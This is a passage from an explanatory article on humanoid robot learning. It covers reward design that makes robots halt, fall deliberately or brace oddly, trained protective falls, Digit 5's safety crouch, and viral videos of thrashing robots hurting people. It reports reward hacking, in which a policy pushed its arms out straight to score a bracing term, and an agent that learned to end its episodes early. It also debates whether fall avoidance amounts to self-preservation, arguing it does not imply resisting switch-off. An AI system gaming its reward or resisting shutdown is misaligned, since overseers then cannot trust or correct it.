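The same incentives can stop a robot from moving at all. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch in *Light-Loco-Parkour* tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The researchers call this "timidity". Halting can be the better policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Over 100 steps, a robot that stands still earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in total, because it misses part of its speed reward. Crossing earns 1 per step, but if half of all attempts end in an immediate fall, an attempt earns only 50 on average.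 Standing still therefore earns more until the robot can cross more than 60 per cent of the time, but it can't improve without trying. To counter this, the researchers added a bonus for moving forward at close to the commanded speed.

Discounting can cause a different kind of delay. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gave a legged robot its main reward at the end of the episode and penalised effort throughout. Since later penalties count less, the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run suddenly towards its target. For example, suppose a two-second walk loses an extra 0.5 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would reduce the total discounted reward by about 32 points if the robot started at once, but by less than 3 if it started five seconds later. A viewer could easily think the waiting robot was making up its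 mind. The researchers countered the delay with a penalty for stalling.

### When falling scores better than standing

Avoiding falls is worthwhile only if the average reward per step is positive. With a survival bonus of 1, the penalties for torque, jerky movement and so on can change the result completely:

| Average penalties per step | Net reward per step | Value of staying up |
|---|---|---|
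| 0.5 | +0.5 | +50 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | +10 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −20 |

Ending the episode immediately is worth 0, so the best policy in the last row is to fall at once. Even if the fall takes half a second, the robot loses only about 4 points, compared with 20 if it stays up. The algorithm is the same in every row, but the robot would appear to be protecting itself in the first two rows and destroying itself in the last.

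Irpan (2018), a machine-learning researcher, describes an agent that a coworker was training to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. Positive reward was hard to reach and negative reward was plentiful, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Irpan calls the policy "suicidal", but says that this and similar stories are second-hand and that he had not seen videos of them. The agent was not a walking robot, but its incentive was the one in the last row of the table.

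Engineers can remove this incentive in several ways. In the example, a one-off penalty of more than 20 for falling would make staying up the better choice again. Zhang and colleagues give termination a weight of −200, compared with −10 for collisions between parts of the robot's own body. Engineers can also stop the reward from going below zero. *Legged robot config*, part of the documentation for the robot-training framework LeggedGym-Ex, lists a setting that uses only positive rewards and is on by default. If this sets every negative total to zero, continuing can never be worse than ending. But a slightly bad movement and a terrible one can then both score zero.

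Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each of their six reward terms between 0 and 1. The weighted sum therefore can't be negative, so a policy can't increase its total reward by falling.

### The part that predicts a fall is missing from the robot

Training often involves a number that drops when a fall becomes likely. In actor-critic methods, this number comes from the critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Another network, the actor, is the policy that chooses joint commands. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually works this way, and *RSL-RL* (2025), the paper on a software library for robot learning, describes PPO as a standard method in the field.

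The critic supplies the prediction that the algorithm compares with what followed each action. A common one-step version of that comparison is:

advantage = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose a robot has begun to stumble and V, the critic's estimate of future reward, has dropped from 100 to 60. If the robot starts to step and V rises to 64, the advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 64 − 60, or about +4.4. If it stands rigid and V drops to 54, the advantage is about −5.5. Training therefore makes the step more likely and the rigid stance less likely.

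A drop in V, the critic's value estimate, is the closest thing in this arrangement to a danger signal, but the robot normally runs without the critic. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to get up from beneath obstacles. Their critic received information that the actor did not, including the robot's true speed. They replaced it with a new, untrained critic between training stages and put only the actor on the robot. Critics can still matter a great deal during training. Huang and colleagues used four, one for each group of reward terms, and their version with a single critic never learned to stand up.

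This rules out one simple account of fear, in which the robot reacts to a sharp drop in its predicted future reward. But the actor still has to respond differently to a steady body and a toppling one, so some of its internal activity probably tracks the difference. In designs where the actor and critic share layers, the network on the robot also retains part of what the critic learned.

Researchers could look for a signal that rises before a fall, but finding one would not establish fear. The torso's tilt rate would also rise before a fall, and the robot's motion sensor already measures it. A stronger case would need evidence that the signal has some of fear's wider effects, such as changing what the robot does later or in unrelated tasks. A policy with frozen weights that maps the latest sensor readings to joint targets has few ways to produce such effects.

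### What four recovering robots earned reward for

Balance recovery is easy to overinterpret because the recovery often looks more specific than the reward behind it.

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated two-dimensional character, modelled on the humanoid robot Valkyrie, without demonstrations. They rewarded it for keeping its torso and pelvis upright and its centre of mass over the foot, at the right height and with little movement. The character learned to tilt its feet and push off with its ankles, as people do, whereas most controllers of the time kept the feet flat. The reward specified balance, so only the method of keeping it emerged from training. They tested the character only in simulation, but later studies moved learned recovery onto real robots.

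Zhang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 mainly by rewarding it for copying recorded human movements. The reward covered the positions, speeds and rotations of its body parts, with penalties for termination, self-collision and exceeding joint limits. No part of the reward concerned the people who pushed the robot with their feet, or the rope that tied its back to a hoist. The robot carried on with its movements despite both, which on video can look like stubbornness or courage. The engineers had prepared it to resist pushes by including random ones in training. With the rope attached, its average position error was about 19 millimetres, compared with 40 for an ordinary PPO policy trained under varied conditions. In simulation, however, it completed only 59 per cent of movements under random forces, down from about 90 per cent without disturbances.

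Huang and colleagues' standing-up policy is a better example of an unplanned recovery. They rewarded a high head and an upright body, and once the robot was up, they also rewarded stillness, a target height and a chosen upper-body posture. They penalised many things, including feet that were too far apart, but gave the robot no movement to copy. Early in training, a simulated upward force of up to 200 newtons helped the robot rise, which faded as the robot improved. The real G1 robot stood up in all 20 of the main trials, on the ground, on a slope, and against a platform and a wall.

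The researchers list recovery from large shoves, without a complete fall, as an emergent ability. Their table of random training conditions includes changes in friction, mass and motor strength but no shoves. The reward for staying upright, however, applied after a shove as much as before it, so training favoured returning to standing from any disturbed position the policy could handle. In heise online's *HoST makes every humanoid robot stand up*, a man hits the robot to keep it down, but it gets up anyway. No reward term referred to the man or his efforts, though the movement can look like defiance. A robot can still hurt someone nearby as it gets up, and a G1 injured a man this way ("Movements mistaken for attacks").

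In November 2026 the Russian science site N+1 ran a headline about the robot from *ROOF*, describing an android that had climbed out from under a table without using vision. The article added that the robot had learned to throw off objects lying on its body. Lu and colleagues had rewarded escape directly, but the coverage makes the robot sound like a trapped creature trying to free itself.

In training, the researchers placed a plate above the fallen robot, measured how far each covered body part would have to move to clear the plate's edge, and added these distances to get the covered depth. The robot earned reward whenever it reduced the covered depth below its previous best in that episode, and more for getting completely clear. It also earned reward for standing and for moving as people do when they get up. The researchers left the policy to determine the direction of escape, which limb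 to use, and whether to move the robot or the plate. When they removed covered depth and clearance from the reward, the success rate beneath a plate that could only be lifted fell from 88.5 to 18.9 per cent.

On the real G1, the policy succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles, including 27 of 35 under the table. It had no image or map of the table, only readings of the robot's own body and its own previous commands. Under a board and a ladder, it succeeded in only 7 of 29 attempts. In some failures, an arm slipped between the rungs as the robot pushed upwards, and the robot then lifted the ladder with it or stalled. A system that understood it was trapped might have pulled the arm back out, but this policy had trained with a single plate, not a ladder.

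### Whether avoiding falls is self-preservation

One can still argue that these policies have a limited but real form of self-preservation, since they reliably keep the robot's body usable and learned to do so because it raised their score in training. Almost every task needs a working body. A robot that runs races, carries boxes or plays goalkeeper will get more reward if it stays on its feet, so training tends to produce fall avoidance even if no reward term mentions falling. Theorists call this kind of goal instrumental because it is useful for reaching other goals. *VIGOR* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a practical version of the point, describing recovery from falls as "essential for continued operation".

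The policy represents neither damage nor its own survival. Its inputs typically describe the body's position and motion, not cracked parts or the cost of repairs. In an ordinary training simulator, a robot that falls starts the next episode undamaged. Damage affects training only if engineers include it in the reward, as some do to make falls gentler ("Postures trained or programmed to protect"). Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* that existing learned methods do not explicitly represent even the balance state, which is much simpler to represent than survival.

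The behaviour of trained policies mostly supports this reply. In two papers, policies produced movements that scored well but were bad for the robot's body. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, poorly timed rewards led the policy to jump or lean at its target just before the episode ended. This would have caused a crash on a real robot, but nothing after the last step counted in training. In *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026), a G1 getting up without vision rotated into a nearby wall.

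Some controllers come closer to representing what will happen to them. Zhang and colleagues' robot has a network that summarises its last 79 steps of movement. They trained this network jointly with a second one, which used the summary to predict the robot's next 20 states. The summary therefore contains information about where the body is heading. But the predicted states are physical, and nothing in the training marks any of them as harmful.

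Someone who accepts all this may still argue that these policies preserve themselves in a thin sense. A beetle on its back rights itself, presumably without any idea of death, and it seems fair to say that the reflex helps preserve the beetle. The disagreement is then largely about whether self-preservation requires a representation of the self and its future, which none of the policies here has been shown to have. If it doesn't, fall avoidance qualifies, but so do many simple mechanisms, and the term doesn't imply fear. The reversal at a penalty of 1.2 per step fits this thin sense, since staying up had value only through the reward it earned.

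The choice of label matters most when people ask what else the robot might do, such as resist being switched off. Training a robot to avoid falls gives little reason to expect such resistance. Episodes also end when their time runs out, and engineers often treat this differently from a fall. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, the algorithm adds the reward the robot could have expected if the episode had continued, so running out of time does not count as a failure. A policy trained this way has no incentive to keep an episode from timing out.

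## Postures trained or programmed to protect

Policies trained to keep a robot upright usually get no reward for how it falls, because the training episode has ended by then. Some engineers now train or program the fall itself, with the stated aim of limiting damage. The resulting postures can look much like incidental ones, but in these cases the engineers intended the protection.

Engineers wrote the first protective falls by hand, so the origin of these postures is clear. In 2002 Fujiwara and colleagues presented UKEMI, a controller for falling humanoids, named after the break-falls of Japanese martial arts. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a predefined falling motion. Other early controllers bent the knees and stretched out the arms on a signal, or steered the robot through a fixed sequence of contacts with the ground. According to Strauch's team,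 this early work was limited mainly to slow robots that fell forwards or backwards.

### A triangle that no reward term describes

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let training determine how the robot falls. Their Unitree G1 falls with its arms bent into a triangle that props its upper body off the floor and its legs spread to lower its centre of mass. An observer would probably say the robot puts its hands out to save itself.

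All nine terms in the reward are penalties. They cover body speed, contact forces, joints that hit their end stops, excessive torque and jerky movement. An extra penalty applies to contact on the head, torso or pelvis. No term specifies a triangle or an arm angle.

The contact terms explain much of the shape. One subtracts roughly 0.001 × F² for each body part, where F is the contact force. If the forces are in newtons, the policy loses 1,000 points for a single impact of 1,000 newtons, but only 250 in total for four impacts of 250 newtons. It therefore scores higher when it spreads the load over several parts, which a bent arm helps it do. The extra penalty for the head, torso and pelvis grows only linearly, at 0.02 points per newton, so it adds just 20 points to the penalty for a 1,000-newton impact. With these weights, training favors spreading out the landing more strongly than protecting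 the head.

The researchers had first rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms. It pushed them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a policy scores well on a reward term without doing what its designers wanted. They dropped that term, and the robot learned to bend its arms under the later reward.

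In simulation they pushed the robot from eight directions with up to 750 newtons while it stood or walked, and in other runs they disabled one leg joint. They compared the falling policy with limp joints, a controller that held the default pose, and an ordinary standing and walking policy. The falling policy produced the lowest contact forces. Compared with holding the default pose, it moved load from the head, torso and pelvis to the wrists. The ordinary policy produced higher contact forces than the default pose, so a robot that keeps trying to balance can damage itself more than one that holds still. With the falling policy, the pelvis regularly hit the ground despite the penalty.

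In the test on a real G1, a researcher pushed the robot over while it walked on the spot, and the team switched on the falling policy at the same moment. The robot formed the triangle. The evidence from these falls is pictures and video, with no force measurements.

### When to stop balancing, and which parts may hit the ground

Outside a laboratory, a robot needs a way to detect that it can't stay up. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a G1 a small network that takes in the robot's tilt, rotation and joint positions 50 times a second. An ordinary controller runs the robot until the network classifies a fall as unavoidable, and then a separate falling policy takes over.

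The researchers trained the predictor on simulated runs disturbed by slips, trips, shoves and delayed sensor data. Its warning time depended on how much of the period before impact they labelled as falling. When they labelled the last 0.1 seconds, the predictor gave 0.29 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.04 per cent of stable states. When they labelled the last 0.4 seconds, the warning time rose to 0.70 seconds and the misclassification rate rose to 0.16 per cent.

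The predictor runs 50 times a second, so even these small error rates could cause frequent needless falls. At 0.06 per cent, the rate for an intermediate setting, evenly spread errors would cause one about every 33 seconds. Ordinary walking should produce fewer, because the simulated runs included deliberate disturbances. The researchers also saw no false alarms when they pushed the real robot in controlled tests. If a false alarm did occur, a bystander would see the robot throw itself to the floor for no visible reason.

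The falling policy's main penalty multiplies the contact force on each body part by a weight that reflects the part's replacement cost and importance. The weight is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. One newton on the head therefore reduces the reward roughly as much as 2,000 newtons on an elbow.

Strauch and colleagues, who work at Disney Research, weight body parts too, for a two-legged robot that weighs 16 kilograms and stands 0.84 metres tall. In their earlier experiments most of the damage had occurred at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, and they set the weights accordingly. Their reward squares the weighted force, so a weight of 4 on the head makes a blow there lose 16 times as much reward as the same blow to the pelvis. The table gives the penalty for equal forces on different parts, relative to the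 torso for the G1 and the pelvis for the Disney robot:

| Body part | Meng and colleagues | Strauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2,000 | 16 |
| Hands | 2,000 | No separate weight |
| Shoulders | 2 | 9 |
| Elbows | 1 | 4 |
| Torso or pelvis | 1 | 1 |

For the G1, landing on an elbow is as good as landing on the torso, and the trained robot braces on its elbows. For the Disney robot, landing on an elbow would lose four times as much reward as landing on the pelvis.

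The G1 learned the rest of its movements in training. It turns its wrists to flip its hands clear of the ground, and it usually pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first. When it falls sideways, it rotates its upper body to land on its torso with its head camera facing up. It sometimes turns its waist through 180 degrees, which no person could do.

Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons, compared with 4,036 when the walking policy kept running through the fall and 3,138 when the joints only damped the motion. Contact with the head, hands or other protected parts fell to 0.7 per cent, from 99 per cent with the walking policy and 56 per cent with damped joints. On a real G1, motion capture showed a peak impulse 22 per cent lower than with damped joints, close to the 18 per cent that the simulation gave for a similar measure. The much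 larger reductions in force were measured only in simulation.

### Postures that people supply

The Disney system also lets a user choose the pose in which the robot comes to rest. During the fall, the reward for matching this pose is gradually increased by a multiplier, u = 3s² − 2s³, where s rises from 0 at the start of the fall to 1 at the end of a blending period. A quarter of the way through this period, u is about 0.16, so a soft impact counts for most of the score. From the end of the period, the pose counts in full.

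Strauch and colleagues describe one end pose in which the robot lies on its front with its arms protecting its head. In a photograph, it could look like someone cowering from a blow. The user would have chosen that pose, and training would have found a way to reach it from almost any stumble. Artists designed ten expressive poses for the experiments, and the team tested them by pushing the real robot over with a stick. The robot showed no noticeable damage afterwards. The system has no fall detection, because the researchers started the system when the robot was already off balance.

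Looking protected and landing softly can conflict. When the researchers gave higher priority to reducing impact, the robot landed more gently but matched its target pose less closely. In another simulated test, they gave high priority to protecting a battery pack on the robot's back. The median force on the pack dropped from 36 newtons to zero, while the average error in the joint angles rose from 0.32 to 0.42 radians. A viewer would have had little reason to guess that the robot was protecting its back.

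In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took the robot's target postures from people. They recorded five videos of people falling and getting up, fitted the movements to a G1 and kept a few key poses from each. The robot learns during training how to move from one key pose to the next. Further reward terms penalise collisions, sudden changes of momentum and rapidly changing forces.

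A single policy handles balancing, falling and getting up, so this system needs no separate trigger. Every five control steps, it selects a new target pose from a stored set. All five videos showed complete falls, and a policy trained on them alone would have treated any minor wobble as a fall. The researchers therefore joined the beginnings of some falls to later stages of getting up, to give the robot examples of regaining its balance.

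Their stated aim is to give humanoids "a single instinct for self-preservation", so researchers as well as journalists describe these movements in such terms. A robot running the full policy landed with a lower impulse and acceleration at the base of its body than one with limp joints. The benefit of adding damage penalties to the human poses is less clear. The peak force inside the joints averaged 41.9 newtons without the penalties and 41.0 with them, with standard deviations of about 20, so the penalties made almost no difference on this measure.

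Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, combined padding with examples of people falling safely. The pads on their 42 kg robot, PM01, stay flexible in normal use and stiffen on impact. Because reinforcement learning without examples often failed to settle on a usable way to fall, the researchers recorded experts falling and trained a policy to imitate them while limiting impacts on the joints. The policy learned to turn the robot so that padded parts reached the ground first. Thicker knee pads, for instance, made a knee-first landing possible.

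Without pads, PM01 suffered severe damage after one or two dynamic falls, but with them it completed more than 30. The pads also reduced the area of its surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. These measurements come from passive falls, so they show how well the pads work but provide little evidence about the learned movement.

### How much training discovered

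Shi and colleagues use the word "discovering" in their title, which is accurate in the sense that they supplied no recording of a triangular posture and no reward term describing one. Their own judgement about a good fall still influenced the result. Their paper starts from the way people brace with their hands, and they penalized contact with the head, torso and pelvis more heavily, which left the arms and legs as the obvious places to land. They also rejected rewards that led to movements they thought would fail on a real robot.

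Of the two G1 policies, Shi's puts load on the robot's wrists, whereas Meng and colleagues' turns the wrists to keep the hands off the floor. If the G1's body alone determined the best way to fall, both policies should have used the hands in similar ways. The weight of 1,000 on the hands is the most likely reason they didn't, although differences between the two simulations may have contributed. In both cases, the designers decided which parts could take the impact before training found a movement.

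The 180-degree waist turn is more likely than the triangle to have been discovered in training, because no person could have demonstrated it. It would help to know whether the triangle appears in every training run, and whether it still appears when the penalty on head, torso and pelvis contact is removed. Shi's team compared whole controllers and did not report removing that penalty alone.

### Digit 5, which "flinches in fear"

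A robot's posture can also be meant to protect people. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid meant to work near people without a safety cage. Tangermann (2026) described a scene from the company's promotional video in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He wrote that the robot "cowers in apparent fear" and drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

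According to Agility's announcement, as Tangermann quotes it, the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on the kind of human presence the system detects. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or waits when a person is some distance away, and may lower itself into a seated position when a person comes very close. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* adds that a separate safety controller triggers these responses and the robot uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do.

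The robot's weight helps explain why it sits. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, almost three times as much as the Digit whose arm swing was described earlier. A factory arm can stop safely when its power goes off, but a standing humanoid would topple, possibly onto the person it was meant to protect. An older Digit had a partial solution. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the robot's emergency stop kept its motors powered until it had come to rest without falling.

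Sitting reduces the danger further, because a low robot is easier to keep stable and falls a shorter distance. If Digit 5's centre of mass were 1 metre above the floor, a fall could release about 1,270 joules. Lowering the centre of mass to half a metre would halve that energy. The robot would also reach less far if it tipped over.

Engineers specified when the robot should respond and what kinds of response it can make. The robot detects people with vision-based sensors and what Agility calls proprietary AI algorithms, so part of the trigger is probably learned. The sitting movement could be a fixed sequence of joint angles or the output of a learned policy that receives a command to sit. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a general-purpose learned controller for Digit, so a learned policy is plausible. None of these accounts specifies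 which method Digit 5 uses.

Digit 5's safety response protects the person who approaches, whereas fear normally protects the animal that feels it. The comparison with fear has some basis in behaviour, because animals also respond more strongly as a threat gets closer. But a car's automatic brakes also respond to a pedestrian at close range, and few people would conclude that the car is afraid. The published descriptions of Digit 5 mention a detected person and a safety response, but none of fear's wider effects.

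Other outlets' headlines did not attribute emotion to the robot. Фокин's (2026) Russian headline, *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*, describes the robot crouching when it and people came dangerously close. Claims Journal's headline, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), gives the purpose but not the posture. Tangermann's article explains the safety function and refers to "apparent fear", but its headline omits "apparent". Someone who reads only that headline would misunderstand whom the crouch protects.

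How well the function protects people is still uncertain. Customers are due to get early access in the first half of 2027, according to techAU. The committee responsible for ISO 25785-1, the relevant international standard, is still reviewing the standard.

### What an onlooker can tell from the posture

An onlooker can sometimes see what a posture does physically. Forearms between a falling robot's head and the floor will take some of the load, whatever caused the posture. If Omni had fallen forwards, its raised hands might have reached the track before its face. That protection would have been accidental, because no account of Omni's training mentions a reward for it.

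An observer cannot tell from a posture alone why a robot takes it or whom it protects. A robot may cover its head because training penalized blows to the head, because a user picked the pose, or because it learned from a recording of a person who fell that way. PM01 landing on its padded knees protects the robot, while Digit 5 lowering itself beside a worker protects the worker, yet both movements could look like kneeling.

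The absence of a protective-looking posture is also weak evidence that a robot was not trained or programmed to protect itself. The G1 with the triangle kept hitting its pelvis although its reward penalised this, and the Disney robot spared its battery pack without any gesture a viewer would recognise as guarding.

A video shows when a movement begins, which a photograph can't. Digit 5 sits down when someone approaches, and the G1 with a fall predictor changes its movement shortly before it hits the ground. Omni ran with its hands high while it was upright and winning, which fits a running gait better than a response to danger. But timing alone can't establish that a movement was trained or programmed to protect, since a robot trained only to keep its balance may also throw out its arms as soon as someone shoves it.

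## Movements mistaken for attacks

The quick arm and leg movements that keep a robot upright can look violent when people are standing nearby. In 2025 and 2026, several videos spread online as footage of robots attacking their handlers or going berserk. In some, the controller was probably running in conditions it hadn't been trained for. In others, the robot was carrying out a kick that a person had supplied, or had mistaken one object for another.

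### How a hanging robot can start to thrash

Engineers often hang a humanoid from a crane or frame during tests so it can't fall. If they switch on a policy that learned to balance on a floor, it still turns sensor readings into motor commands, but those commands no longer have their usual effect.

A robot hanging from a cable swings and leans, and the motion sensor in its torso registers the tilt. Many policies get no direct reading of foot contact, so their only sign of the missing floor is that the legs move too freely. In training, a forward lean usually led to a fall unless the robot pushed down with its toes or took a step, so the policy commands these movements in response to a forward lean whether or not there is a floor.

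The correction works only if the foot has something to push against. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that a leg swinging through the air and a leg planted on the ground follow different physics. Engineers commonly simplify controllers by assuming the feet stay on the ground while the hands work.

To see how large the difference is, suppose a robot weighs 47 kg, its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ankle, and an ankle motor pushes the toes down with a torque of 40 newton-metres (these numbers are invented). With the foot flat on the floor, the torque acts on the whole body, whose moment of inertia about the ankle is at least 47 × 0.9², or 38 kg·m². The body therefore accelerates backwards at about 1 radian per second squared. In the air, the same torque mostly turns the foot. If the foot and the motor's rotor have a combined inertia of 0.05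 kg·m² and nothing damps the movement, the foot accelerates at 800 radians per second squared. It turns half a radian in about 0.035 seconds, which is less than two policy steps, while the torso's tilt barely changes.

The tilt can therefore last much longer than it did in training, where the robot soon regained its balance or fell, which ended the episode. A robot dropped from 10 centimetres lands after 0.14 seconds, so ordinary walking practice contains almost no examples of both feet in the air for a whole second.

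A persistent error doesn't by itself make a robot thrash. A policy that uses only the current readings gives the same joint targets for as long as those readings stay the same, so a robot held at a fixed tilt might freeze in an odd pose. The movements grow only if each correction makes the next one larger. This could happen if the swinging legs push the torso the other way, or through the policy's own previous output, which it usually receives as an input. If each correction increases the error by 10 per cent, then at 50 corrections a second the error grows about elevenfold in half a second, and a 3-degree lean becomes a 32-degree one.

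The motors limit how much torque a joint can produce. With the stiffness of 80 from the earlier shoulder example, the commanded torque for a joint 2 radians from its target is 160 newton-metres. Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree* quotes the manufacturer's maximum for the G1 as 120, so the motor would deliver only 120. If the target then jumps to the other side, the limb swings back with the same torque.

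| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The motion sensor registers a tilt | Established, because these robots measure tilt |
| The policy commands a correction | Established as what balance training produces, though the exact command is unknown |
| The body responds differently without a floor | Established physics |
| The error persists | Inferred, since it depends on how the cable holds the robot |
| The commands grow or reach the motors' limits | Inferred from the violence of the movements on video |

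The reports on the two 2025 incidents below don't include the motor commands or sensor logs needed to confirm the inferred sequence of events. A tether also doesn't always set off such a sequence, and it didn't with Zhang and colleagues' roped G1.

### Two hanging robots in 2025

In May 2025 a clip appeared on Reddit of a humanoid robot flailing its arms and legs close to two handlers. It appeared to be a Unitree H1, which is about 1.8 metres tall. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* cites a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs, which said that the robot was at a public event and that a tether held its head to a stand when its handlers switched it on. According to the channel, this might have upset the robot's balance and led to large corrective movements. New Atlas also considered it possible that the handlers had run a program that didn't execute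 as expected. Unitree had not confirmed either account.

Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents the tether explanation as fact. It describes a feedback loop in which the robot's corrections became increasingly aggressive, and says "investigators" concluded that this was a known failure mode. It names no investigator, institution or report, and the engineers and experts it mentions are also anonymous. It places the robot in a Chinese factory, but then explains the head tether as common practice at public demonstrations.

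The two articles also share an error, which suggests they are not independent. Both give the H1's joint torque as 365 pound-feet, but New Atlas gives the metric figure as 360 newton-metres, which is about 265 pound-feet. Either one article copied the wrong number from the other or both copied it from another source. The "investigators" can't be identified, and their conclusion may be the YouTube channel's conjecture repeated with more confidence.

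The July incident has a better source. On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a San Francisco company that stages robot fights, posted a video of the team's robot DeREK thrashing until it brought down the crane it was hanging from. Liv wrote that the robot had "completely lost his mind" and asked people to make the clip go viral so he could pay for repairs. He then gave a more useful explanation, which Futurism quotes: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

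A full-body policy controls the arms as well as the legs. RoboVerse's *Unitree RL*, a guide to training software, describes a full-body setup for the G1 with 29 joints and a lower-body one with 12. With a lower-body policy, DeREK's legs might have thrashed while something else controlled its arms. Liv's explanation therefore fits the video, where all four limbs flail. It also puts the blame on his own team.

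Later retellings changed the account. In a Futurism article from the following month, the writer Ashlee Vance, who had interviewed Liv, describes a robot that could not "depend on its usual stability mechanisms". In eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will ‘Be The Next UFC’* (2025), the robot "lost his stability sensors". That is a different fault, because a hanging robot's sensors can work properly while its corrections fail. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* adds a feedback loop, but presents it as an inference from what Liv said.

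Reports disagree on which model of robot DeREK was. Futurism said it appeared to be a G1, while Dynamic Business and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, call it an H1. None of them quotes REK on the model. eWeek describes REK's "current heavyweights" as 90 kg Unitree robots, but that weight fits neither model, since Unitree lists the H1 at about 47 kg and the G1 is lighter. eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robots Fight in San Francisco, Sparking New Boxing League Plans* reports that a later REK show used 4.5-foot Unitree robots, which matches the G1's height, but DeREK may not have been among them. More reports identify DeREK as an H1, and that is more likely, but it is unconfirmed.

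Ngo also notes that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. The suspicion is reasonable, since REK sells robot combat as entertainment. But even if the team started the policy on purpose, Liv's explanation of why the robot thrashed could still be right.

### A bleeding nose, and harm without intent

In early 2026 a G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it. According to another Futurism report, the robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and struck him in the nose. The video shows him squatting with a bleeding nose.

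The usual explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robotics company. In a post that the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reproduces with the date 18 February 2026, he wrote that Unitree trains its robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". He said the kick came during such an attempt. Unitree's account is missing, and Chen may have a commercial interest in criticising the company. Futurism found his explanation plausible because G1s often, though not always, thrash like this in other videos of falls.

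The robot may instead still have been running its performance policy, which would have had little or no training on the ground if falls ended its training episodes. *Embrace Contacts* points out that earlier humanoid research generally assumed that only a robot's feet and hands touch its surroundings, which isn't true of a robot on its back. It is hard to tell from the video which policy was active, but a software log could show it.

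The man would have been hurt just as badly whichever policy it was, because the energy a joint can put into a limb doesn't depend on the movement's purpose. That energy is the joint's torque times the angle it turns through. At 120 newton-metres over half a radian, it is up to 60 joules, about as much as a 6 kg weight gains by falling a metre. A real motor delivers less at high speed.

A robot's lack of intent can even make it more dangerous to be near. A person who stumbles will usually try not to kick someone who comes to help. A standing-up policy can learn to do the same only if its training includes people, or at least obstacles it must not hit, and the real robot's sensors can detect them. Without such training, the policy loses no reward for a kick that would hit a bystander. Chen called for Unitree to treat the injury as a high-priority safety problem, and that request stands even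 if he is wrong about the cause.

Futurism also cites a whistleblower at Figure who warned that the company's robots were strong enough to crush a human skull. He said that one malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a deep gash in its steel door. This is one person's allegation, made in a lawsuit according to Τα Νέα, but it concerns the same danger of a powerful limb moving where someone is.

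### Movements copied from an operator

Some kicks have a simpler source, a person whose movements the robot is copying. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the groin while it was imitating his martial-arts moves. Futurism's one-sentence account doesn't describe the equipment, but *Hidden Details in Unitree's Latest WILD Humanoid Robot Demos* describes a Unitree system in which the operator wears a full-body motion-capture suit.

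If the robot faces its operator and copies his forward kick, it kicks towards him. A delay makes this worse, because the operator may have lowered his leg and stepped closer by the time the robot's foot arrives. The robot in such a system is copying the operator's movement and has no instruction to keep its distance from him.

A robot that copies an operator's movements also reproduces gestures the operator never meant for it. In December 2025 a Tesla Optimus fell over in Miami, and viewers thought its hands moved like those of a remote operator taking off a headset. They suspected a hidden operator rather than an attack. This is plausible, because an operator who removed a headset without first disconnecting the arms could send exactly that movement to the robot. But a robot that is losing its balance may also throw up its hands, so the resemblance alone can't establish which happened. A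 recording of the commands sent to the robot would settle the question.

### Routines with a person in the way

A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a G1 in a blue clown wig spinning round and kicking a small boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* quotes one viewer who wrote, "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." According to the newspaper Shanghai Daily, which NDTV cites, the boy was not seriously hurt, and his mother complained that the staff had reacted slowly.

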